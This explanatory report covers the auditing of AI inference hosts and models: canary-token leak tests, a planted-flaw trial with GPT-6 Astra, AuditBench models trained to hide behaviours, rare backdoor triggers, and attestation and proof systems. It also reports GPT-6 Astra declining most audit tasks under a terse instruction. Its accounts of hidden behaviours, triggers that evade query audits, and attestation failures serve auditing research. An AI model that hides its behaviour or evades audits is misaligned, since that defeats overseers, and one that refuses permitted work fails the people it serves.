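A ZDR promise would have helped to a different extent in each case. At Together AI, the thief took stored prompts, so storing none would have prevented the theft. Together AI has since made ZDR the default for new accounts. At Phala, the attacker could read prompts as they arrived, so deleting them afterwards would not have protected anyone. At Novita, the host could have deleted its own copies, but the prompts would still have gone to a company whose handling of them it did not control.

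Atlas Cloud, another reseller of MiniMax models, told customers to treat every secret they had sent to three of those models as exposed. This is sensible advice even if MiniMax's explanation is correct, because replacing a password takes little effort and a customer cannot verify who saw it.

OpenRouter plans to run tests like Dragos's continuously, and it will require assurances and validation before it restores an endpoint's ZDR status. Canary tokens alone would be poor validation, since a host could store prompts and still pass if it never used the secrets. OpenRouter is also checking network routes for requests that hosts forward to other companies, a problem that the tokens often cannot pinpoint. Establishing that a host deletes prompts would require inspecting its storage and logs, or using protected hardware that prevents the host from reading prompts.

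### Unnamed hosts and missing denominators

Dragos did not name the hosts with break-ins, and by 1 December OpenRouter had not named the three it removed. Neither has said whether they are the same three. Three companies, Together AI, Phala and Novita, have published notices, but a notice is not evidence that OpenRouter removed the company that wrote it. OpenRouter says some affected hosts have published nothing.

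Researchers have reasons to withhold companies' names. With several companies on a route, a researcher could accuse the wrong one, and naming a host before it has expelled an attacker could put its customers at more risk. But withholding names hurts customers whom nobody has notified. OpenRouter can write to its own users, but someone who reached the same host directly or through another reseller cannot know which passwords to replace unless the host or that reseller tells them.

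Dragos also has a commercial interest in the findings. It sells threat detection and software supply-chain security, and the full title of its report includes the claim that the reader's AI supply chain "needs canaries". This is a reason to check how it chose and described its cases, but not to dismiss them. Two companies' responses are better evidence than Dragos's word alone. MiniMax made the embarrassing admission that its system had visited addresses from prompts, and OpenRouter investigated for itself and then removed hosts it had been earning money from.

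Outsiders have less evidence about how common such leaks are. OpenRouter's announcement links to Dragos's report and to the hosts' notices, but not to a dataset. Even with two million prompts, the risk at a typical host depends on how many hosts received them and how many went to each. Three break-ins would be alarming if there were only ten hosts, but among several hundred they would suggest that most customers had been safe from this kind of theft, or that most thieves had not used the secrets.

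Others could calculate these rates from a table with one row per prompt, giving the date, the route, the privacy flag, the type of secret and the time of any use. Dragos could replace the hosts' names with codes and leave out the secrets. A host that Dragos has contacted privately can check the claims about its own servers, but without records like the raw replies that Bruckner published, other researchers cannot test whether a different company on the route is a better explanation.

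## A blinded trial of auditing by queries alone

Nobody knows how many hosts kept Dragos's prompts without using a secret, so nobody can calculate how often canary tokens miss a leak. Most audits of live services have this problem, because only the company knows what faults are there to find. To measure a miss rate, an auditor needs systems with known faults, like the six endpoints that the shadow API researchers set up to check their fingerprints. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, ran a larger trial of this kind. They planted flaws in models that predict how stroke patients will fare, then asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to find the flaws through queries alone.

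### The models, the flaws and the blinding

The data came from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in 36 countries. Each model used 25 facts about a patient, such as age, blood pressure and drowsiness. Liu and Yang trained four kinds of model: a logistic regression, a neural network, gradient-boosted trees and an explainable boosting machine. They trained one of each kind to predict death within six months and another to predict death or dependency at six months, which made eight clean models. Three flawed copies of each brought the total to 32.

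The models returned log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the predicted risk. Lowering the log-odds by 1.0 reduces a predicted risk of 50% to 27%.

| Flaw | What the researchers changed | Example | Runs that found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-predicted subgroup | Lowered the log-odds by 1.0 for patients who meet two or three conditions | Women with hemianopia, the loss of half the field of vision | 24 of 24 |
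| Reversed risk factor | Turned the effect of a known danger sign into its opposite | Drowsiness lowers the predicted risk | 21 of 24 |
| Implausible step | Raised or lowered the log-odds by 1.0 above a cut-off | Risk jumps for patients who joined the trial more than 24 hours after their stroke | 24 of 24 |

Liu and Yang gave each model a random identifier and fixed the scoring rules before the first run. The prompt was the same for a clean model and its flawed copies. It asked for problems of these three kinds but did not mention planted flaws.

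GPT-6 Astra's only tool was a calculator that ran short programs and returned the audited model's log-odds for any patients GPT-6 Astra invented. Each call could run for up to 60 seconds and return up to 20,000 characters. The programs could not access files, the internet or the model's parameters. The code that added the planted flaw was inside the calculator, and error messages in an early version exposed it. The researchers fixed this before the first run. Afterwards they checked all 1,219 calls from the query-only runs and found no attempt to look inside the calculator.

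GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times in separate sessions, for 96 runs. A typical run took 16 minutes and 12 calls. One call could request predictions for thousands of patients, so the same audit could cost far more on a service that charged per prediction.

### One planted flaw from first query to conclusion

GPT-6 Astra found the flaw concerning women with hemianopia, in a neural network that predicts death, in all three runs. The steps below show one way to find it, with invented predictions that keep the arithmetic simple. The auditor makes up a 70-year-old man without hemianopia, then changes his sex, his vision and finally both:

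| Patient | Log-odds | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Man, no hemianopia | −2.0 | 12% |
| Woman, no hemianopia | −2.1 | 11% |
| Man with hemianopia | −1.5 | 18% |
| Woman with hemianopia | −2.6 | 7% |

Being a woman lowers the log-odds by 0.1, and hemianopia raises them by 0.5. If the two effects were additive, a woman with hemianopia would have log-odds of −1.6, or a risk of 17%. The model returns −2.6, a departure of −1.0.

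The auditor has no reason at first to try this pair, but can test every pair. The inputs include 21 yes-or-no facts, which form 210 pairs. The starting patient, the 21 single changes and the 210 double changes take 232 predictions. A program can repeat this for many patients of different ages and blood pressures. If the departure for women with hemianopia stays near −1.0 across these patients, it is not specific to one patient. Adding a third condition, such as an age limit, tests whether the affected group is narrower.

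The auditor then reports the group and the size of the departure. Liu and Yang's scoring program counted a subgroup as found if the reported departure was −0.5 or lower and

overlap = patients in both groups / patients in either group

was at least 0.5. An auditor who wrongly limited the flaw to women over 65 would still pass if they made up 70% of the true group, because the overlap would be 0.7.

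The queries show that the model gives these women a lower risk than its other predictions imply. Only patients' outcomes can show whether that lower risk is wrong, because women with hemianopia might really survive more often. Liu and Yang tested 601 unexpected relationships that GPT-6 Astra had found in the clean models, and 11% held in later patients, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs. As in the face audits, queries also cannot reveal the cause, which here was a line of code that somebody added.

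### Detections, misses and false alarms

GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs (96%). The three runs on each model always agreed, so the effective sample size is 24 flawed models, and the 95% confidence interval is 80% to 99%.

All three misses concerned a logistic regression in which the researchers had reversed the effect of visuospatial disorder, a difficulty in judging where things are. This was the smallest of the reversed effects. The disorder had raised the log-odds of death by 0.29 on average, while the others ranged from 0.44 to 1.75. Size may not fully explain the misses, because GPT-6 Astra always found the reversed effect of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. That reversal changed the affected patients' log-odds by 0.63 on average, only slightly more than the 0.58 for the missed flaw. An auditor must know the correct direction of an effect to recognise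 a reversal, and the direction may be less obvious for visuospatial disorder.

A flaw could be easy to find even if it affected few patients. Reversing the effect of unconsciousness in one model changed the predictions for only 1% of patients, but the auditor found the flaw in all three runs. The prompt listed unconsciousness as an input, so the auditor could make up as many unconscious patients as it needed.

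False alarms were a bigger problem than misses. The 96 runs listed 1,132 problems, and the scoring program could check 1,089 of them against the audited model. Of these, 655 (60%) failed:

- 412 described a real feature that was smaller than the minimum of 0.25 in log-odds.
- 79 described something that the model did only for some patients.
- 164 described something that the researchers could not find in the model.

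Liu and Yang defined these categories after seeing the results. The 164 reports are the clearest false alarms and make up 15% of those checked. Most of the rest were reports of small steps, which are unavoidable in the two kinds of model that predict in steps.

On the clean models, 21 of 24 runs reported at least one problem, so a hospital that rejected every model with a reported problem would reject nearly all the clean ones. The order in which problems are listed helps only when the model has a large flaw. The planted flaw came first in 68 of the 69 successful runs, but in 11 of the 21 runs that reported problems on clean models, the first problem listed was not in the model. Each report names an input or a group, so a short program can check it with more queries.

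A script the researchers wrote for the purpose found all 24 flaws, and none of its 45 reports failed the check. The comparison favours the script, because the researchers knew the three kinds of flaw, gave it a list of established risk factors and used the scoring program's own measures. GPT-6 Astra had to devise its own search and supply the medical knowledge. But the prompt listed the kinds of problem to report, so the trial does not show how well GPT-6 Astra would find other kinds.

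### The same auditor with the weights

Liu and Yang also ran six audits with the model's weights loaded into the calculator. These covered only the two clean neural networks, so they tested how well GPT-6 Astra could describe a model, not whether weights help it find flaws. In every audit, GPT-6 Astra had to write a formula that imitated the model's predictions. Formulas written with access to the weights reproduced 95.1% of the variation in log-odds, compared with 94.7% for those written without it.

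Liu and Yang's earlier *Computation, not weight access* (2026) did compare detection with and without the weights. They trained a network on simulated patient records that left out many deaths among women farmers over 65. With a calculator, GPT-6 Astra found the affected group in all three runs with the weights and all three without. With the weights in its prompt but no calculator, it found the group in at most two of three runs.

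With no tools and a one-sentence instruction, GPT-6 Astra declined 17 of 21 audit and repair tasks, mostly because the question had no single correct answer. It declined none when a longer instruction told it to choose the most defensible reading and continue.

Access to weights has not helped much with auditing language models either. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to have a hidden behaviour, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation, and not to admit it. An AI investigator identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs through ordinary chat. This rose to 58.0% with its best tool, which had another model write many texts for the audited model to continue. Tools that read or changed the model's internal activity did worse than this tool. The scoring was generous, since one correct guess out of ten counted as success, and a commercial chat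 service may not let customers have the model continue raw text. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, also often failed to use what the tools revealed, so a better investigator might gain more from access to a model's internals.

### Why rare triggers defeat a query budget

An auditor would soon try most of the inputs that set off these planted flaws. Suppose instead that a model has 20 yes-or-no inputs, which allow 2^20, or about a million, combinations, and that it fails on exactly one of them. The chance of finding the failure with 10,000 random queries is

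1 − (1 − 1/1,048,576)^10,000 ≈ 1%

A 95% chance of finding the right combination of settings would take about three million queries. Changing one input at a time does not help, because the model behaves normally until all 20 settings are right. By contrast, the subgroups in the stroke trial covered 6% to 13% of patients, so 10,000 random patients would include at least several hundred affected ones.

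An auditor with a reason to look in a particular place has fewer combinations to search. For example, if a former employee reveals 13 of the 20 settings, only 128 combinations remain, and the auditor can try them all.

Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, planted a less extreme trigger in three small networks that screen radiotherapy requests. The networks should have sent every request with a missing anatomical structure to a physicist, but they passed those with a treatment volume between 212 and 216 cubic centimetres. About one random request in 400 has both a missing structure and a volume in that range. The auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, could test 150 requests. Even if an auditor suspected the missing-structure rule and spread 50 requests evenly over the permitted volumes, the requests would be 6.5 cubic centimetres apart and could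 all miss the trigger.

Claude Opus 5.5 found the trigger in one of the three networks through queries. When it had the weights but could not run code, it found the trigger in a different network. The weights fully determine how a network behaves, but an auditor still has to recognise the trigger in them.

### The argument over inside access

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that queries can show that a failure exists, but no finite number of them can rule one out without further assumptions. They want auditors to have white-box access, which covers the model's weights and internal activity and permission to retrain it. They also want "outside-the-box" access to training data, code, documents and the company's own test results.

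Casper and colleagues argue that an auditor with the weights can calculate how a small change to the input would move the output, and use this to search for failures instead of guessing. Retraining the model slightly can bring back a dangerous ability that safety training had suppressed. An auditor inside the company can also test the model separately from the filters around it, and trace a bias to the training data. They add that a company that knows the test questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying flaw, and that a weak audit can do harm by creating false confidence. To protect trade secrets, they propose secure rooms, confidentiality contracts and interfaces that run an auditor's programs without releasing the weights.

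*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Auditors can apply the same test to models of any design, repeat it easily and observe how the system behaves in practice. Customers buy a service, whose behaviour can differ from what the model's weights alone would suggest. For example, inspecting Kimi K2's official parameters would not have revealed the vLLM faults that spoiled its tool calls. Outside auditors are also independent. Buolamwini and Gebru did not need a company's permission to test its product or publish the results, and others could repeat their test a year later. This defence is weaker if a host can recognise the auditor's requests.

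The planted-flaw trials are evidence against requiring access to weights for every audit, since queries were enough to find large flaws in small models. They do not resolve the objection about rare failures, and they did not test the value of company records, which can change an assessment even when the auditor never uses the model. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models pursuing aims their developers did not intend, was low. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the internal version of that report. In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low. But examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested,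 which queries to Claude could not have revealed.

As a condition of inside access, Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but it did neither. In November it did redact most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying the details could help other developers. METR published its main conclusions and described what was missing, but readers cannot check those conclusions themselves, as they could in a query-only audit by repeating the queries.

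## Proofs of which model ran, supplied by the provider

A provider can let customers check which model answered them, without revealing its weights or internal records, by supplying evidence that is extremely hard to fake. The computer's hardware can sign a statement of the code it is running, or the provider can produce a mathematical proof that particular weights gave the answer. Both methods need the provider's cooperation, but either can in principle expose a change to a single weight, whereas an equality test often misses an 8-bit copy of the model.

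### How a protected machine identifies its code

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area that a processor isolates from all other software on the machine, including the owner's. Intel, AMD and Nvidia sell chips with this feature, and Nvidia's recent data-centre graphics processors can run language models inside one. Some hosts use TEEs to offer private inference, in which customers send encrypted prompts that the host itself should be unable to read. Andrew Miller describes a typical arrangement, which works roughly as follows:

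1. The host publishes the source code of its serving software. Anyone can build the software and calculate its fingerprint, a short number that changes if any part of the software changes.
2. The processor measures the software that the protected machine has loaded and signs a certificate containing the fingerprint. This certificate is called an attestation.
3. The customer's software checks that a genuine chip signed the certificate and that the fingerprint matches the published one.
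4. If both checks succeed, the customer's software encrypts the prompt so that only the protected machine can read it.

Public logs can keep old certificates, so an auditor can later check what ran on a given day.

The certificate identifies the software but not the model, because a genuine chip could run the published software with any weights loaded. Cai and colleagues point out that customers therefore also need a way to verify a fingerprint of the weights. They add that the serving software has to be open source so that outsiders can tell what code its fingerprint identifies.

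To measure the cost, they ran Llama 3 8B on one Nvidia H100 graphics processor with and without the protection:

| Requests at once | Delay before the first token, without → with | Tokens per second, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 → 71 milliseconds | 117 → 99 |
| 64 | 68 → 79 milliseconds | 971 → 943 |

Hosts charge for output, and a busy host lost less than 3% of it. The test used a small model on a single processor, so the result may not hold for models that need many processors.

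Attestation replaces trust in the host's honesty with trust in the chip maker. The host keeps the machine in its own building, so the chip has to resist physical tampering as well as hostile software.

### Failures at private-inference hosts

Three cases that Miller describes show how private inference can fail even when the protected hardware works as designed.

An attacker took over a Phala server that was running in a bypass mode meant for developers. An open-source developer had already reported that Phala's live traffic was passing through software in this mode. The attacker had also broken into Phala's monitoring dashboard, which was outside the protected area. Miller judges that the TEE would have stopped the attack if Phala had used it properly.

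NEAR AI, another private-inference host, had the protection on, but the software inside it was flawed. NEAR AI served models with SGLang, which has a control address for updating a model's weights. Anyone who can reach that address can make the server run their code, and NEAR AI had not set a password for it. Between 6 and 8 November 2026, an attacker reached the address through a second flaw, in NEAR AI's own software, and ran malicious code. Customers could not have detected the problem by checking the fingerprint, because the published software itself contained the flaws. In August, teemoon, a company that makes an app for NEAR AI, had reviewed the code and noted the missing password, but it missed the two flaws that made the attack possible.

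The weakness at Venice was in the encryption of answers. The customer's software sends a key that the protected machine uses to encrypt its reply, but this key travels in an unencrypted part of the request, which Venice's server rewrites every time. Someone in control of the server could insert their own key and read the answers. This design flaw is not evidence that anyone did so. Four volunteer reviews of the same code since March, including one by Miller, had missed the flaw.

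Publishing code therefore helps only if somebody competent reads it. Miller knows of no bug bounty programme for this software and of only one professional audit, a 2025 review of a component that both Phala and NEAR AI use.

### FlashProve's three steps

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces FlashProve, a prototype that does not rely on special hardware. Anthropic built it with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. It uses a zkSNARK, a short proof that lets someone confirm the result of a computation without repeating it or seeing its secret inputs. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's open-weight model with 400 billion parameters.

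The provider first commits to the model's weights by encoding them, then computing and publishing a fingerprint that binds it to exactly those numbers. This took about 39 minutes for Maverick, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. The provider does this once per model, and one commitment covers about 16 million requests. Each customer downloads about 6.5 MB to get started.

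The second step comes after the model has answered. The provider runs the prompt and the answer through the model again and records the calculations. Since all the text now exists, the model can process it in one pass instead of generating one token at a time. From the record, the provider produces a proof that, at each position checked,

token in the answer = token with the highest score under W, given all the text before it

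where W is the set of weights behind the published fingerprint.

Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model. In its mixture layers, each token goes through one shared block of parameters and one of 128 others, so only about 17 billion parameters are used for each token. 孙 (2026), in *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* ("Verifying an AI's identity in 17 seconds: Anthropic open-sources a provable inference system that can catch model swaps"), explains that FlashProve does the computationally heavy work only for the blocks that the model used, and also proves that the model chose the right blocks. Without that proof, a provider could send tokens through the wrong blocks and still prove that it had done every multiplication correctly.

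In the third step, the customer checks the proof. A check can be much cheaper than the original computation because random tests expose errors. Suppose a provider multiplies two matrices and claims this result:

| First matrix | Second matrix | Claimed product |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 5, 6 | 19, 22 |
| 3, 4 | 7, 8 | 43, 50 |

The customer picks two random numbers, say 1 and 2, and multiplies the second matrix by them, which gives 5 + 12 = 17 and 7 + 16 = 23. Multiplying the first matrix by 17 and 23 gives 63 and 143. The claimed product multiplied by 1 and 2 also gives 63 and 143, so it passes. If the provider had claimed 51 instead of 50, the last number would have been 145 instead of 143. For matrices with 5,000 rows and columns, this test takes about 1,700 times fewer multiplications than computing the product.

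FlashProve needs more elaborate mathematics because its customer has neither the weights nor the intermediate results. The provider also must not be able to choose the random numbers, so proofs of this kind derive them from a hash (a scrambled digest) of what the provider has already fixed. This prevents the provider from adjusting its claims to suit the test.

The customer's computer checks the answer using the fingerprint, the prompt and a proof of about 19 MB. This takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on one, and doesn't require a graphics processor. The designers aimed for 128-bit security, meaning that forging a proof should take about 2^128 attempts.

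### The cost of each proof

One H100 took about 58 seconds to produce a single proof and 223 seconds to produce a batch of 24, or 9.3 seconds each. At a rental price of $3 an hour, a proof would cost about 5 cents alone or 0.8 cents in a batch. According to 孙, the batch needed 72 times as much processor time as vLLM took to read the same requests, and 94 times as much as vLLM at its highest load. A server takes longer to write a token than to read one, so the ratio may be lower for requests with long answers.

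The reported speed of 110 tokens per second counts all 1,024 tokens in each request, but in the main test each proof covered only one output token, the first after the prompt. The researchers also checked every token of the reply and found no measurable increase in time. If only those reply tokens are counted, the speed was 39.1 tokens per second.

Even so, FlashProve is a large advance. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that only one earlier system had produced a proof for Maverick, and that it took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. That proof filled 93.6 GB and took 17.7 hours to check. The earlier test ran on a DGX Spark, which is much less powerful than a server with an H100, so the times are not directly comparable. Proof size doesn't depend on the machine's speed, though, and FlashProve's proof is about 5,000 times smaller.

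### Answers that FlashProve cannot yet cover

A request and its answer can together contain at most 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 English words. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* describes a rival system from the company Attestable, announced in August 2026, with a limit of about 16,000 tokens. However, the rival system's published results are from an early test version.

FlashProve also works only if the model always picks the highest-scoring token, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic presents FlashProve to verify AI models* (2026) notes. Many services draw tokens at random, so a faithful answer would usually include at least one lower-scoring token.

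The arithmetic causes a similar problem. FlashProve proves a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers, while hosts normally use floating-point numbers. When two tokens are nearly tied, the two versions can output different ones. An honest host that answered with its ordinary software might then be unable to prove its answer.

Customers also need the complete text that the model processed. A host that inserts a system prompt would have to reveal it, which would settle many of the doubtful cases in earlier audits. But when a model reasons before answering, its answer depends on that reasoning, which companies often keep secret. FlashProve could cover those answers only with an extension that hides part of the text.

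Because the proof comes after the answer, it cannot prevent harm from a tampered answer. If an attacker made a programming assistant return malicious code, the customer might run the code before the check failed.

The software may contain errors. The researchers used Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to prove that their protocol accepts only true claims and does not leak the weights. They also wrote a slow verifier in Lean, which agreed with the fast one on every test proof. However, Pogorelec reports that Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the working code all match. A mistake in the verifier could cause it to accept a false proof. The program that generates proofs has not been formally checked in this way, and a mistake there could leak information about the weights.

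### What a valid certificate or proof leaves unproved

Both methods tie an answer to a model's fingerprint, but someone still has to confirm which model the fingerprint belongs to. A provider could commit to a small model, sell it under a large model's name and still supply valid proofs. For an open-weight model, the developer or an independent auditor could confirm that the fingerprint matches the official weights. For a closed model, customers would have to trust the developer or an auditor with access to the weights.

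The FlashProve test shows that a model's name may only loosely describe the model that was run. The researchers used a 4-bit copy of Maverick that a third party had published and converted it to whole-number arithmetic, so their proofs are about a compressed version of the model.

A proof also doesn't show that the model is accurate or fair. If Microsoft had supplied one with every answer in the first Gender Shades audit, its service would have made the same errors. But proofs could make the results of such audits more useful. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a workshop summary from the research organisation FAR.AI, points out that they would let users check whether the running model is the one that outside evaluators tested. A host could then no longer answer auditors with one model and customers with another.

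The two methods differ most on privacy. FlashProve hides the weights from the customer but doesn't hide the prompt from the provider, which can read, store or share it. HD Moore's team found planted secrets leaking from several hosts, so many customers may care more about privacy than about which model answered. Attestation can help if the published software deletes prompts and no unprotected system handles them, but the failures at Phala and Venice show how much this protection depends on those conditions.

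Anthropic also proposes that regulators could use proofs to confirm that a company is running approved models on its hardware instead of training stronger ones. As 孙 notes, such proofs would show only that the company had answered the requests they cover. It could be training another model at the same time.

### Cost, cooperation and adoption

| | Hardware attestation | FlashProve | Equality test |
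|---|---|---|---|
| Work for the host | Run protected machines; publish the software and fingerprints | Publish a fingerprint; produce the proofs | None |
| Added cost | Under 3% of output on a busy server in Cai and colleagues' test | 72 to 94 times the normal processor time | The auditor's queries and reference copy |
| What the customer must trust | The chip maker, the published software and the host's set-up | The mathematics and the verifier | The reference, and that test requests get normal treatment |
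| Use by November 2026 | A few hosts | None | Research audits, without the hosts' consent |

Private-inference hosts carry at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's traffic, according to Miller, and OpenRouter has sent nothing to Phala since 11 November. Use may grow if large companies adopt private inference, which OpenAI said in November it was testing. Neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory plans to deploy FlashProve, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту* ("Anthropic is working on a system for confirming the identity of AI models"). Anthropic has released the FlashProve code so that others can improve it.

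If an auditor has the model's weights, evidence that takes less computation may be enough. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider sends a compact fingerprint of the model's internal activity with its answer. The auditor can then recalculate that activity and compare it with the fingerprint. This suits open-weight models, but only the developer could do the check for a closed model.

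Customers could also reduce the processor time spent on full proofs by asking for only a few. If the customer received the answers and then picked one in 100 at random for the host to prove, the host's processor time would rise by 72% to 94% at the measured ratios. As with ordinary queries, about 60 checks would probably be enough to hit at least one substituted answer if the host substituted 5% of them. The host would be unable to prove that answer, so the auditor would not have to recognise it from its text. Unless the customer sent the prompt and answer back, the host would have to keep the text until the customer chose, which conflicts with a promise of zero data retention.

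Hosts that cheat have no reason to adopt either method voluntarily, so customers or marketplaces would have to require one. So few honest hosts currently supply such evidence that its absence is only a weak sign of cheating.
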